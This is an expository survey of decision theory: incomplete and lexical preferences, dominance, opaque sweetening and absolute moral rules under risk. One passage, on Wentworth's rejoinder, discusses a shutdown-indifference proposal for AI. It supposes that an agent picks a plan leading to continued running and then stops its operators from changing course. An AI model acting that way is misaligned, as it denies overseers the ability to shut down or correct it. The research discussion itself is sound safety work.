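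An agent avoids this if it always trades the two utilities off at the same rate. Let the first utility have weight w, between 0 and 1, and the second have weight 1−w. On heads, (0, 1) has the higher weighted sum only if w is below 1/3. On tails, (1, 0) has the higher sum only if w is above 2/3. No value of w meets both conditions, so an agent that always maximised the same weighted sum would never follow the third plan. It would follow the second plan if w were between 1/3 and 2/3, the first if w were higher and the fourth if w were lower.

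More generally, if an agent has finitely many plans and can randomise between them with any probabilities, every plan that no other plan dominates maximises a weighted sum of the utilities, with all weights positive. With two utilities, the average scores of all its plans fill a polygon when plotted, because mixing two plans gives every point on the line between them. An undominated plan lies on the polygon's upper right edge. Through any point on this edge, we can draw a downward-sloping line that has no part of the polygon above it. The slope of this line gives a pair of positive weights, and the plan maximises the sum of the utilities with those weights. The same reasoning works for any finite number of utilities. Conversely, no plan that maximises a sum with positive weights is dominated.

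This result depends on allowing randomised plans. In Levi's example, no weighting favours phased withdrawal from Iraq, but that policy is dominated only if the leaders can toss a coin between the other two.

A weighted sum is itself a utility function, and ranking every option by it gives a completion of the agent's preferences. So an agent that avoids dominated plans acts, within a given decision problem, exactly as some agent with complete preferences might. The result doesn't determine which completion. In the coin example, the agent can use any weights, as long as they are the same for heads and tails. Choosing the weights at random can also leave the agent worse off. If it tosses another coin to choose between the first and fourth plans, it averages (0.75, 0.75), which is worse than the second plan.

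### Does planning ahead make completion unnecessary?

The AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen argues that results like these vindicate the case for completeness. An agent whose future contains many chance events may face many different trades that could be used to exploit it, so it must complete its preferences in advance or risk following a dominated strategy.

For example, an agent might be offered a choice between the egg and an album that has a 90 per cent chance of being intact and a 10 per cent chance of being water-damaged. The agent prefers the intact album to the damaged one but cannot rank either against the egg, so it tosses a coin whatever the album's condition. It ends up with the egg half the time, the intact album 45 per cent of the time and the damaged album 5 per cent of the time. It would do better to take the egg whenever the album is damaged and four times out of nine when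 the album is intact. It would still get the egg half the time, but it would get the intact album the other half. An agent that was indifferent between the egg and the intact album might behave this way.

Elliott Thornley replies that an agent can get these gains by planning. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, with an even chance of a later offer to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. If it expects to accept that offer with probability p, taking the anchovy is a lottery that gives it pepperoni with probability p/2 and anchovy otherwise. The agent can compare this lottery with the mushroom pizza and choose whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, neither choice is dominated. Thornley argues that this method works for decision trees of any size.

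He then argues that an agent will not choose a worse option if it knows about a better one. If it doesn't know, it may miss the better option, but it has no reason to change its preferences because it is unaware of the loss. Wentworth objected that an agent can think about the future without knowing which trades it will be offered, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley's method partly answers this objection, since an agent can assign probabilities to offers it is unsure of.

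But predicting its later choices is not enough for the agent in the coin example, because the toss comes before any choice. After heads, it has no preference between (2, 0) and (0, 1), and no later choice remains that could help it decide. It has to settle on a plan for both results before the toss and then carry it out. So Gillen is right that an agent that wants to avoid dominated plans must fix how it will trade off its utilities across the chance events it foresees. Thornley is also right that the agent can do this by adopting a plan, without coming to prefer (2, 0) to (0, 1).

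A short-sighted agent may gain nothing by completing its preferences. Thornley imagines two equally likely series of offers, each starting with a choice between the egg and the album. In one, an agent that takes the album can later swap it for the egg and a dollar. In the other, an agent that takes the egg can later swap it for the album and a dollar. An agent that cannot tell which series it faces, and takes the egg with probability p, misses a gain with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1−p), which is a half whatever p is. Completing its preferences so that it always takes the egg, or always the album, therefore makes no difference. If one series has a probability of 0.6, the right fixed choice can reduce the chance of missing a gain to 0.4, but an agent that foresees the offers can reduce it to zero.

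### Acting like a completion and having one

Sami Petersen argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even if its choices in one decision tree fit a completion of them. Suppose an agent with a preference gap between the egg and the album can choose from the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album. It will take the egg with a dollar or the album, as it might if it were indifferent between those two. If the album with a dollar then replaces the plain egg, an indifferent agent would have to take the new option. The agent with the gap may still take the egg with a dollar, so treating it as indifferent gives the wrong prediction.

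The discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* includes a further example in which the agent makes two choices and keeps both items. It first chooses between the egg and the album with a dollar, and then between the egg with a dollar and the album. It should not take the plain egg and then the plain album, because it could have had both with a dollar each. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, permits the other three combinations. No complete ranking that values the two items separately would permit all three. Such a ranking would have to place the egg equal to the album with a dollar, and the egg with a dollar equal to the album, which is impossible if adding a dollar always makes an item better.

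Gillen answers that this kind of incompleteness is useless to anyone designing an agent. The agent will still follow only one of the three combinations, and each of them fits some completion of its preferences. Designers who are happy with several complete rankings could pick one and build it in. This objection is fair if the agent makes one plan for everything it will ever face. If it makes a new plan for each new problem, its later choices may fit a different completion, and the one the designers would have built in would predict those choices wrongly.

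### What happens when new options appear

An agent that remembers what it turned down might also fill its gaps gradually, without deciding to. Petersen calls this worry trammelling, meaning that repeated choices shrink the set of options the agent may choose. Wentworth raised it against Thornley's policy, suggesting that the agent fills each gap only when it settles a choice across it, by adding a preference. Thornley agreed that the agent's preferences could become complete this way, but only after it had chosen from a sufficiently wide range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

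Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows its decision tree or can assign probabilities to the possibilities. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, and each is five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way, and walking has not given it a preference.

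The argument doesn't cover options that the agent never imagined, so Petersen proved separate results for trees that grow unexpectedly but contain no chance events. If the new branches lead only to outcomes that were already available, the agent remains as free to choose as before. New outcomes can restrict its choices. Suppose it gives up the egg for the album, believing that this is its last choice, and then gets an unexpected offer to pay $1 to swap the album for the egg. It has no preference between keeping the album and accepting the offer. An extended version of Petersen's rule in effect fills this gap by forbidding the swap, because the agent knew it could have had the egg for free.

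The extended rule does not settle every choice. If an agent has transitive preferences and cannot rank some options against each other, and no other prospect is better than any of them, the rule never forces it to choose one over another. Petersen also considers agents that can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. If eggs, albums and violins are three such classes, the choice between the best egg, the best album and the best violin always remains open. Such an agent always has at least as many open options as there are classes.

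The result about classes holds only if comparability is transitive, meaning that an agent that can rank X against Y and Y against Z can also rank X against Z. Comparability is not transitive for the agent with u₁ and u₂. It can rank the album at a cost of $5, which scores only 1 and 3, below both the egg and the free album, but it cannot rank the egg against the free album. The result therefore applies only to gaps that no amount of money would close. Ordinary hard choices rarely involve such gaps, although a designer might aim for them.

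### Wentworth's rejoinder

Wentworth replied that Petersen had only removed the problem by definition. On this reading, an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality picks one of several permissible plans at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. All the trammelling happens at the first step. The agent's later behaviour still matches complete preferences, even if nobody could have predicted which plan it would pick.

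The objection matters because Thornley hopes to use gaps to build AI systems that will not try to influence whether people shut them down. Wentworth pointed out that an agent might find both shutting down and continuing to run permissible, pick a plan that leads to one of them, and then stop its operators from changing course. Petersen agreed that Dynamic Strong Maximality does not prevent this by itself. Thornley's proposal adds further requirements, and it needs the gaps to ensure that the agent has no reason to make one shutdown time more likely than another.

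The exchange led Wentworth to ask, more precisely, whether the agent's behaviour would reveal a gap in its preferences. It would if the agent refused to pay to switch between X and Y in either direction, still paid to improve each of them, and kept refusing to switch across enough different versions of the two. Bewley's inertia produces this pattern.

Another reader objected that an agent cannot keep to this pattern and also take every gain. If it can swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg and a dollar, it must either trade across the gap or miss the dollar. Petersen answered that the agent may still end up with either the album or the egg and a dollar, so the gap between those two outcomes remains. That is correct, but it won't reassure someone who relied on the agent never to give up the egg. An agent that looks ahead will trade across a gap whenever doing so leads to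 something it prefers to what it has, so only an agent willing to forgo such gains can be counted on not to trade.

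## What goes wrong when options are both incomparable and risky?

Gaps in an agent's preferences can cause trouble even in a single choice, if chance decides what the agent will get. In *Take the Sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare imagined two closed boxes. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two incomparable prizes goes into which box, and the agent doesn't see the result. It does see a dollar go into the right-hand box. If the prizes are the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, the boxes contain:

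| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| left box | egg | album |
| right box | album and $1 | egg and $1 |

Philosophers call this opaque sweetening because the dollar sweetens a box that the agent cannot see into. The agent is clearly permitted to take the sweetened box, but philosophers disagree about whether it is required to.

### Judging by chances or by states

The left box offers an even chance of the egg or the album. The right box offers the same chances, plus a dollar either way. The left box has an expected score of 8 on one of the two utility functions used so far and 6 on the other. The right box has 9 and 7, so it is better when the boxes are judged by the chances of each prize.

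But if the coin landed heads, the agent is choosing between the egg alone and the album with a dollar, and it has no preference between them. If the coin landed tails, the agent is choosing between the album alone and the egg with a dollar, and again it has no preference. So the agent knows that it does not prefer what is in the right box to what is in the left.

Hare gave two arguments that the agent must take the right box. The first is that the dollar is a reason to take it, and the agent knows of no reason to take the left one. The second is that the agent's chances are the same as in a simpler case, where a single box holds the egg or the album and the agent can take it with or without an extra dollar. In that case, it obviously must take the dollar. Hare also gave two arguments that the agent may take either box. The first is that the agent knows it would have no preference if it could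 look inside, and it seems permissible to defer to a better-informed version of oneself. The second is that it seems permissible to take either of two things when one knows that one prefers neither.

Hare leaned towards a theory called prospectism, which allows an option if and only if some completion of the agent's preferences gives it the highest expected utility. Every completion values the egg and the album more with a dollar than without, so the right box always has the higher expected utility. A rival theory, deferentialism, lets the agent use a different completion for each state. The agent could use u₁ for heads, which gives the egg 10 and the album with a dollar 7, and u₂ for tails, which gives the album 8 and the egg with a dollar 5. The left box then averages 9 and the right box 6, so the agent may take the left box and forgo the dollar.

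### The case for leaving the dollar

Bales and colleagues reject the requirement to take the right box. They assume that the agent's choice does not affect how likely the states are, and defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an action if, in every state, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. The left box meets this condition, so the agent may take it.

They answer the argument from reasons with another pair of boxes. A fire has destroyed someone's possessions, and a charity offers a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. She cannot rank the vouchers. The charity also puts a dollar in the right box, and a suit in both boxes if the coin lands heads:

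| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| left box | casual voucher and suit | suit-shop voucher |
| right box | suit-shop voucher, suit and $1 | casual voucher and $1 |

She wants the suit with the casual voucher far more than any other outcome, because then she can dress for both work and home, so she should take the left box. Yet if she lists her chances of each item separately, the boxes offer equal chances of the suit and of each voucher, and only the right box adds a dollar. Bales and colleagues conclude that reasons apply to whole outcomes and that one cannot count the dollar by itself.

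The example shows that counting items separately fails when an item's value depends on what comes with it. In Hare's case, the dollar adds the same value whether it comes with the egg or the album, so the objection does not apply.

Bales and colleagues reply to the single-box analogy by considering different odds. If a die decides what is in the single box, the agent should still take the dollar, whatever the odds. But suppose that, in the two-box case, the egg goes into the right box only if the die lands on six. Prospectism then permits either box. They say that prospectism requires the dollar only when the odds are exactly even, which they find a strange fit for the intuition behind it.

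That is true if the agent's completions can favour the egg or the album by any amount, but it isn't true of our agent. Let p be the probability that the egg is in the right box. The right box scores 7 + 4p under u₁ and 9 − 4p under u₂, and the left box scores 10 − 4p and 4 + 4p. The right box is better under both whenever p is between 3/8 and 5/8. Outside that range, one box is much more likely to hold the egg and the other the album, so the agent is largely choosing between an egg and an album, and a dollar isn't enough to settle that choice.

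### Stochastic Dominance against Statewise Maximality

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, treat the dispute as a clash between two principles:

- Stochastic Dominance: a rational agent prefers gamble G to gamble G′ if, for every final outcome X of either, G is at least as likely as G′ to yield something the agent likes at least as much as X, and for some outcome G is more likely to do so.
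- Statewise Maximality: if a rational agent may, in every state, fail to prefer the outcome of G to the outcome of G′, then it may fail to prefer G to G′.

Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer the right box, but Statewise Maximality does not. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) counts this case in favour of Stochastic Dominance, which settles which box to prefer even though the agent has no single utility function to maximise.

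The usual definition of Stochastic Dominance must be revised when preferences are incomplete. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* gives a counterexample based on work by Jeffrey Sanford Russell. Suppose G gives two apples and two oranges with probability 0.68 and nothing otherwise, while G′ gives equal chances of two apples, two oranges, or all four fruits. G has a 0.68 chance of at least two apples, and G′ has only a two-thirds chance. The same holds for oranges, so G dominates G′ under the usual definition. But G has a 32 per cent chance of nothing, whereas G′ always gives something. The revised definition divides each gamble's probability into slices and pairs the slices of one gamble with those of the other. G dominates only if, under some pairing, its outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. Hare's right box meets this stricter definition,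 because we can pair the egg and a dollar with the egg, and the album and a dollar with the album.

Francis and Gustafsson first argue against deferring to one's better-informed self. Suppose one ticket gives the egg plus a dollar on heads and only the egg on tails, and another does the reverse. The agent knows that it will not be indifferent between the tickets once it learns how the coin landed, but it should still be indifferent now. So an agent cannot always adopt an attitude just because it knows that its informed self will have it, and defenders of the left box have to explain why a lack of preference is special.

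Another defence is that choosing well is only a means to getting outcomes one prefers, and the right box is certain not to yield one. One way to make this precise is to ignore every state in which the agent has no preference between the outcomes, and to let the other states decide. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to a cycle. With three equally likely states, it gives:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
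|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | egg and $1 | album | egg |
| G₂ | egg | egg and $1 | album |
| G₃ | album | egg | egg and $1 |

The agent prefers G₁'s outcome to G₂'s in state 1, G₂'s to G₃'s in state 2, and G₃'s to G₁'s in state 3. It has no preference between their outcomes in any other comparison. It would therefore prefer G₁ to G₂, G₂ to G₃, and G₃ to G₁.

They also give a positive argument for the right box. If a fair coin will decide whether the agent gets the egg or nothing, it should not matter to the agent which side of the coin brings the egg. The same goes for the album or nothing. Now take four gambles over three equally likely states:

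| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | egg | album | nothing |
| 2 | nothing | album | egg |
| 3 | album | nothing | egg |
| 4 | album | egg | nothing |

Each gamble differs from the one above only in swapping a prize with nothing between two states, so the agent should be indifferent between the two gambles. This step uses the Sure-Thing Principle, under which the agent should ignore any state where two gambles give the same outcome. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. These give the same outcome in state 3, so the agent should not care which of the other two states brings the egg and which brings the album.

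The left box is therefore as good as a box that holds the album on heads and the egg on tails. The right box is better than that box however the coin lands, because it holds the same prize plus a dollar. So the agent must prefer the right box to the left, and Statewise Maximality is false if gaps are rational at all.

The argument's starting assumption concerns only prizes that the agent can rank, so it doesn't presuppose the conclusion. Anyone who denies this assumption has to care whether a fair coin awards a prize on heads or on tails. The Sure-Thing Principle is easier to dispute, since the preferences Allais described violate it. But a defender of the left box who rejects the principle for that reason still has to explain why it should fail here, where attitudes to risk play no part.

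### A gamble with no preferred prize

An agent who takes the dollar still faces a harder problem, which Harvey Lederman set out in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. In the paper's example, a consumer can trade two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. For each trade, she has no preference between making it and keeping what she has, but she would gladly make both. Someone offers her a coin toss that makes the first trade on heads and the second on tails. On average she would gain one apple and one orange, which she would gladly take for certain. Yet she doesn't prefer either result of the toss to what she has now.

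The paper states Independence for weak preference and adds a new principle, in which the support of a prospect is the set of outcomes to which it gives a positive probability:

- Independence: f ≽ g if and only if αf + (1−α)h ≽ αg + (1−α)h, for every prospect h and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- Negative Dominance: if f ≻ g, then o ≻ o′ for some outcome o in the support of f and some outcome o′ in the support of g.

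Negative Dominance forbids her to prefer the toss. One might accept this and say the mistake is using averages, which don't show which gains and losses occur together. A toss between gaining four of each fruit and losing two of each has the same average, but she prefers one of its prizes to what she has.

Proposition 2.2 rules out this easy answer. It assumes that she judges prospects by their averages when only one kind of fruit varies, a condition called Unidimensional Expectations. This is what it means to value each fruit steadily and to be neutral about risk. The proposition also assumes that she weakly prefers one bundle to another exactly when it has at least as many of each fruit. It states that no preferences can meet these conditions and also satisfy both Independence and Negative Dominance.

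To see why, write (4, −2) for gaining four apples and losing two oranges:

1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good as (0, 0), and so is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By Independence, a quarter chance of each of these four outcomes is also as good as (0, 0).
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Each change adds four fruits, so by Independence the new prospect is better than (0, 0).
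4. Two of its outcomes, (0, 4) and (−4, 4), have the same number of oranges and average (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), have the same number of apples and average (4, −2).
5. By Independence, the prospect is therefore as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2). She must prefer this coin toss to (0, 0), which contradicts Negative Dominance.

The proof still works if the consumer is less rigid than the proposition assumes, and would give up one orange for four apples but has no preference about giving it up for two. A more general version allows her to be averse to risk, as long as each gamble in one fruit is worth the same to her as some definite amount of that fruit, and each amount is worth the same as some gamble between a larger and a smaller amount.

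### The price of each way out

She could give up Independence. Proposition 3.1 shows that Negative Dominance is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and with using averages whenever she can rank all the possible outcomes of a prospect. Such an agent takes the dollar in Hare's case and accepts the toss between gaining four of each fruit and losing two of each, but need not accept the toss between the two trades.

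The drawback is that step 2 or step 5 must fail, even though each half of the prospect is exactly as good as what replaces it. Both fail in the theory used to prove Proposition 3.1. People usually reject Independence to allow for risk aversion, but this consumer is risk-neutral. Lederman admits in *Of marbles and matchsticks* to having no explanation for why Independence should fail here.

She could instead give up Negative Dominance, as an agent does if a set of utility functions represents its preferences and it values each fruit at its average. Lederman calls the result bizarre. If she can keep what she has or make either trade, she may choose any of the three. But if her only alternative to keeping what she has is a coin toss between the trades, she must toss, although she has no special liking for coin tosses. Levi's rule removes the mismatch by forbidding her to keep what she has in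 the three-way choice, but it still lets her keep it when only one of the trades is available, which Lederman finds implausible.

Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance is the principle at fault. In their example, a job offers a choice of two pay packages. The first is $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The second is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone may sensibly prefer the first package to the toss because it is better on average in both respects, even if she can't rank it against either result. Lederman suspects opponents of Negative Dominance of fetishizing features of the gamble as a whole, while Francis and Gustafsson accuse its supporters of fetishizing overall rankings instead of caring about the considerations behind them.

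The pay example is persuasive, and the two utility functions suggest why. Suppose a necklace scores 7 under u₁ and 5 under u₂. The agent can't rank it against the egg, which scores 10 and 4, or against the album, which scores 6 and 8. A coin toss between the egg and the album scores 8 and 6, so the agent prefers the toss to the necklace. This preference has a basis in the prizes, because under each utility function one of them is better than the necklace, the egg under u₁ and the album under u₂.

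Another option is to give up Unidimensional Expectations altogether. An agent can satisfy Independence and Negative Dominance if it prefers one prospect to another only when every utility function that never decreases with more fruit gives the first at least as much expected utility. But some of those functions depend only on whether any apples are lost. A serious drawback is that the agent would therefore have no preference for a coin toss that wins a hundred apples on heads and loses one on tails over doing nothing.

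### When the gamble affects several people

A similar conflict arises when each dimension is a person. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, consider two people and two lives that we cannot rank, one as an artist and one as a banker. A coin decides who leads which life:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect 1, first person | artist | banker |
| Prospect 1, second person | banker | artist |
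| Prospect 2, first person | slightly better artist | banker |
| Prospect 2, second person | slightly better artist | banker |

Prospect 2 gives each person better chances, because it improves the artist's life without changing the probabilities. But each outcome of prospect 2 is incomparable with each outcome of prospect 1, so Negative Dominance implies that prospect 2 is not better.

The opposing principle, Personal Good, applies when each possible person is equally likely to exist under both prospects. It says that if one prospect gives everyone chances at least as good by the standard of Stochastic Dominance, and gives someone better chances, then it is better overall. Tarsney and colleagues prove that Personal Good and Negative Dominance together rule out incomparable lives, given two further assumptions. The first is that if two lives are incomparable, so are outcomes that differ only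 in which of those lives one person leads. The second is that such incomparability survives some small improvement or worsening. The same argument applies if one of the "lives" is never existing, which many philosophers consider incomparable with at least some lives.

Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument against incomparability, but also consider alternatives. Egalitarians may reject Personal Good, because it concerns only each person's chances and not how equal people end up. But Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural response for someone committed to incomparability is to reject Negative Dominance. They suggest replacing it with a weaker principle, on which one prospect is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the rankings, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The toss between the egg and the album meets this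 condition. So does prospect 2, since every completion must rank either the improved artist's life or the banker's life at least as high as the other, and so favours one of prospect 2's outcomes.

### What the agent loses

An agent that follows Statewise Maximality may give up the free dollar by taking the left box, and it will do so half the time if it picks at random. In a single round, nobody can identify a loss, since the agent does not prefer what it missed. The loss appears when the agent makes many such choices. Suppose that it plays a hundred rounds, keeps everything it wins, and values each further egg or album as much as the first. A hundred right boxes would then have about a 99 per cent chance of leaving it better off under both utility functions than a hundred left ones. If the agent treats the hundred rounds as a single choice, Statewise Maximality no longer supports always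 taking the left box, because in most states the agent prefers the collection from the right boxes.

The loss can be larger than a dollar. Lederman gives an example with marbles and matchsticks that works equally well with fruit. In one coin toss, the consumer loses four apples on heads and wins four on tails. In another, she loses two oranges on heads and wins four on tails. She has no preference between the two outcomes on heads, or between the two on tails, so Statewise Maximality lets her choose the apple toss. But on average she gains nothing from that toss, and would gain one orange from the other. Deferentialism goes further and permits her to turn down a coin toss in which she would either win a hundred matchsticks or lose one.

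Opaque sweetening itself must be rare, however. The boxes have to be arranged so that one holds the egg exactly when the other holds the album. If a separate coin flip decided each box's prize, both boxes would contain the same kind of prize half the time, and in those cases the agent would prefer the box with the dollar. The odds also have to be close to even. If one of the agent's utility functions puts the egg $20,000 above the album, the other puts it $20,000 below, and the sweetening is worth $1,000, the chance that the egg is in the right box must be between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent. Outside that range, the agent may take either box even if it judges them by their expected utilities.

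Lederman's kind of gamble is more common, because it requires only a risky option that is better on average in every respect but whose possible results each involve a hard trade-off. Jobs, investments and public policies often have this form. An agent that obeys Negative Dominance may refuse the toss between the two fruit trades each time someone offers it. If it refuses a hundred tosses, it gives up about a 99.9 per cent chance of ending up with more apples and more oranges. Negative Dominance allows it to prefer all hundred tosses together to none, because some of their combined results are better than what it has, but does not allow it to prefer any one toss alone.

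The problem in Hare's case comes from the decision rule. An agent with incomplete preferences can still satisfy Stochastic Dominance, either by using a set of utility functions or by following the theory behind Proposition 3.1. It can therefore take the dollar without ranking the egg against the album.

Lederman's result bears more directly on the agent's preferences, because an agent whose preferences have no gaps can satisfy both Independence and Negative Dominance. Lederman takes this as weak evidence for completeness. We can easily tell which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more, and our difficulty in comparing two casino bets casts no doubt on the value of the bills. Similarly, trouble in ranking gambles may reveal little about whether we can rank the outcomes themselves. Tarsney and colleagues also show that Personal Good and Negative Dominance conflict even when a ranking has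 no gaps, if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. One prospect can then give every possible person better chances than a second prospect does, even though the first is certain to make total welfare negative and the second is certain to make it positive.

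## What does an agent do when one goal outranks another at any odds?

An agent with a lexical preference can rank every option, so it avoids the problems caused by incomplete preferences. But when its choices involve risk, it may end up acting only on its highest goal.

### Safety first, and money only in a tie

Like the lover of candy bars, a lexical agent compares expected values on its first goal and considers the second only in an exact tie. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, examines this rule for an agent whose first goal is to avoid a catastrophe. Suppose the agent is a courier, the catastrophe is its own death, and the only other thing it cares about is money. It can take either of two roads:

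| Road | Probability of death | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| valley | 0.000001000000 | $100 |
| ridge | 0.000001000001 | $1 billion |

The risk of death is one in a trillion higher on the ridge road, so the agent takes the valley road. It would do the same if it were offered a trillion dollars to take the ridge road. An agent that followed expected utility theory and wanted $10 to accept a one-in-a-million risk of death would want only about a thousandth of a cent for the extra risk on the ridge road.

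The example assumes that money cannot make the agent safer. If a billion dollars could buy better medical care, the agent would probably take the ridge road, but only because doing so would raise its overall chance of survival. It would consider the money's other uses only when choosing between equally safe options.

### Why exact ties are so rare

When there is no risk, most choices don't affect whether the agent lives or dies, so the options tie on survival, its first goal, and it chooses by money, its second. Under risk, the probability of death can be any number between 0 and 1. If the probabilities for two roads vary continuously and independently, the chance that they match exactly is zero. Almost every choice the agent makes, such as whether to cross the street for a better lunch, changes its risk of death slightly, so it almost never considers its second goal.

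Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, argue that the lexical rule is unreasonable mainly when differences are marginal, and that many real choices contain no marginal differences. For example, they consider two Samsung phones, one with 64GB of storage for $479.99 and one with 128GB for $599.99. A buyer who cares first about price gives up half the storage, but saves $120 rather than a cent. This is a good defence of the rule for choosing phones, but it does not extend to risk, because even a goal with only two possible results, such as staying alive, has an expected value that can differ between options by an arbitrarily small amount.

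### Chasing the best and refusing the worst

A lexical agent can go wrong by pursuing tiny chances of the best outcome. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose a donor who accepts this can support either poverty relief or an art school. Almost anyone trained and paid to try has at least a slight chance of producing a masterpiece. If any such chance takes priority, all charitable money should go to art and none to people whose lives are barely worth living. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of an enormous gain, and they define a negative version for bad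 payoffs.

An agent can also go wrong by refusing to accept even a tiny chance of the worst outcome. In Stefánsson's example, a government is deciding whether to impose a lockdown during an epidemic, and it has defined a catastrophe as x patients needing intensive care. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most x − 1, and the government decides that the economic gain from staying open is worth it. Then the least reliable expert arrives late and predicts x. If the government gives this prediction any credence, no economic gain can justify staying open, even though one more patient makes the epidemic only very slightly worse.

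The government in this example can still act, because a lockdown is available. An agent risks paralysis when it treats its first goal as a ban on any risk. If it must never do anything that might kill an innocent person, it cannot drive, cook or open a window. It cannot sit still either, since someone might die because it failed to help. An agent that minimises the risk avoids this problem, because a finite set of options always includes a least risky one.

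In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) shows that if the worst outcome has a value of minus infinity, every option with some chance of that outcome has an expected value of minus infinity. All of these options are then equally permissible, including the most dangerous. Giving each option a list of finite values, one for each goal in order of priority, avoids this. In Lee-Stronach's example, an official who ranks pedestrians' safety above passengers' pleasure must decide whether to raise a speed limit. Raising it has an expected safety score of −50 and keeping it has −0.1, so the official keeps it.

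Lexical rules also have practical defenders. In *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* (2021), Bartha and DesRoches use a lexical rule to state precisely the idea that a government should guard against severe harm even when the science is uncertain. They argue that a simple priority can be justified when nobody can estimate the probabilities and utilities well enough for an ordinary calculation. Stefánsson accepts that the rule may sometimes do better in practice. That is a reason to use it as a rough guide, but it doesn't justify letting the least reliable expert decide the policy.

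### The risk argument against absolute moral rules

Many moral theories contain rules that no amount of good can override, such as a ban on killing the innocent. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) examines how such a rule applies when we don't know whether an act would break it. In one example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose the rule forbids shooting someone who endangers others by accident but allows shooting an attacker, and we don't know whether the skier is acting on purpose.

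Huemer extends the argument to every theory that gives one reason lexical priority over another. If an act has probability p of breaking the rule, a defender of the rule has three options:

- Forbid the act whenever p is above 0. This is far too strict. Any act might break a promise that the agent has forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid everything.
- Forbid the act only when p is 1. The rule then almost never applies, because we are almost never certain.
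- Forbid the act whenever p is above some threshold between 0 and 1.

The threshold can permit two acts separately but forbid them together, even though it looks the most reasonable. Suppose we may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is no more than 10 per cent. Two skiers on different mountains each threaten ten people, and each has an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent. Judged separately, each shooting is permitted. But if we shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent, which is over the threshold.

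Some acts are harmless separately but dangerous together. In Huemer's example, cutting either of two wires will defuse a bomb, but cutting both will set it off. Cutting the red wire is therefore acceptable only if we leave the blue wire alone. Shooting one skier, however, has the same effects whether or not we shoot the other, so it's hard to see how two permissible shots could add up to a forbidden pair.

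With a threshold, whether an agent should do two acts can also depend on whether it considers them separately or together. Suppose two struggling artists need $10,000 each, and with that support each has a chance just below the threshold of producing a masterpiece. A donor with $20,000 who considers the gifts separately should give all of it to the poor. But the chance that at least one artist produces a masterpiece is above the threshold, so a donor who considers the gifts together should support both artists.

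### Can a threshold be saved?

Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm to the innocent, and hope that people can at least be certain of their own intentions. Smith and Jackson doubt that people can. Huemer adds that uncertainty would remain even if they could, because one can intentionally harm someone who, like the skier, may or may not be innocent.

Another reply applies the threshold to everything the agent does. Once we have shot one skier, we may not shoot the other. Huemer points out that this would rule out any large criminal justice system, though it may be acceptable for two acts. Suppose the courts convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.01 per cent. After 1,054 independent convictions, the chance that they have punished at least one innocent person exceeds the 10 per cent threshold, and they would have to stop. If jurors instead counted only the risks they had personally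 taken, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury.

One could also apply the threshold to each possible victim, so that no particular person faces more than a 10 per cent risk. The courts can then continue, because each defendant faces only a small risk of wrongful conviction. But Huemer describes a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Shooting the man exceeds the threshold, but destroying a city does not, because each inhabitant has only a 10 per cent chance of dying. The rule therefore requires the soldier to kill a million people, which is a decisive objection to this version.

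Lee-Stronach replies that the contradiction disappears once a moral theory specifies whether its rule applies to the risk to particular people or to the risk that anyone will be harmed. That is right, since each version of the rule gives a single answer. But the example of the courts is a problem for one version and the example of the ten cities is a problem for the other, so making the rule consistent doesn't make it plausible.

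Lee-Stronach argues that people should disregard remote possibilities because their time and attention are limited, and they will protect their highest goal better by doing so. In one version of the speed-limit case, raising the limit has a 0.1 per cent chance of a safety loss of 1,000, and keeping it has a 45 per cent chance of a loss of 2. The expected losses are 1 and 0.9, so a lexical agent keeps the limit. If the official ignores the 0.1 per cent chance, raising the limit looks perfectly safe, but the official has then ignored the larger of the two expected losses. Lee-Stronach concedes that a more capable agent might be able to take tiny probabilities into account, and would then have no such reason to ignore them.

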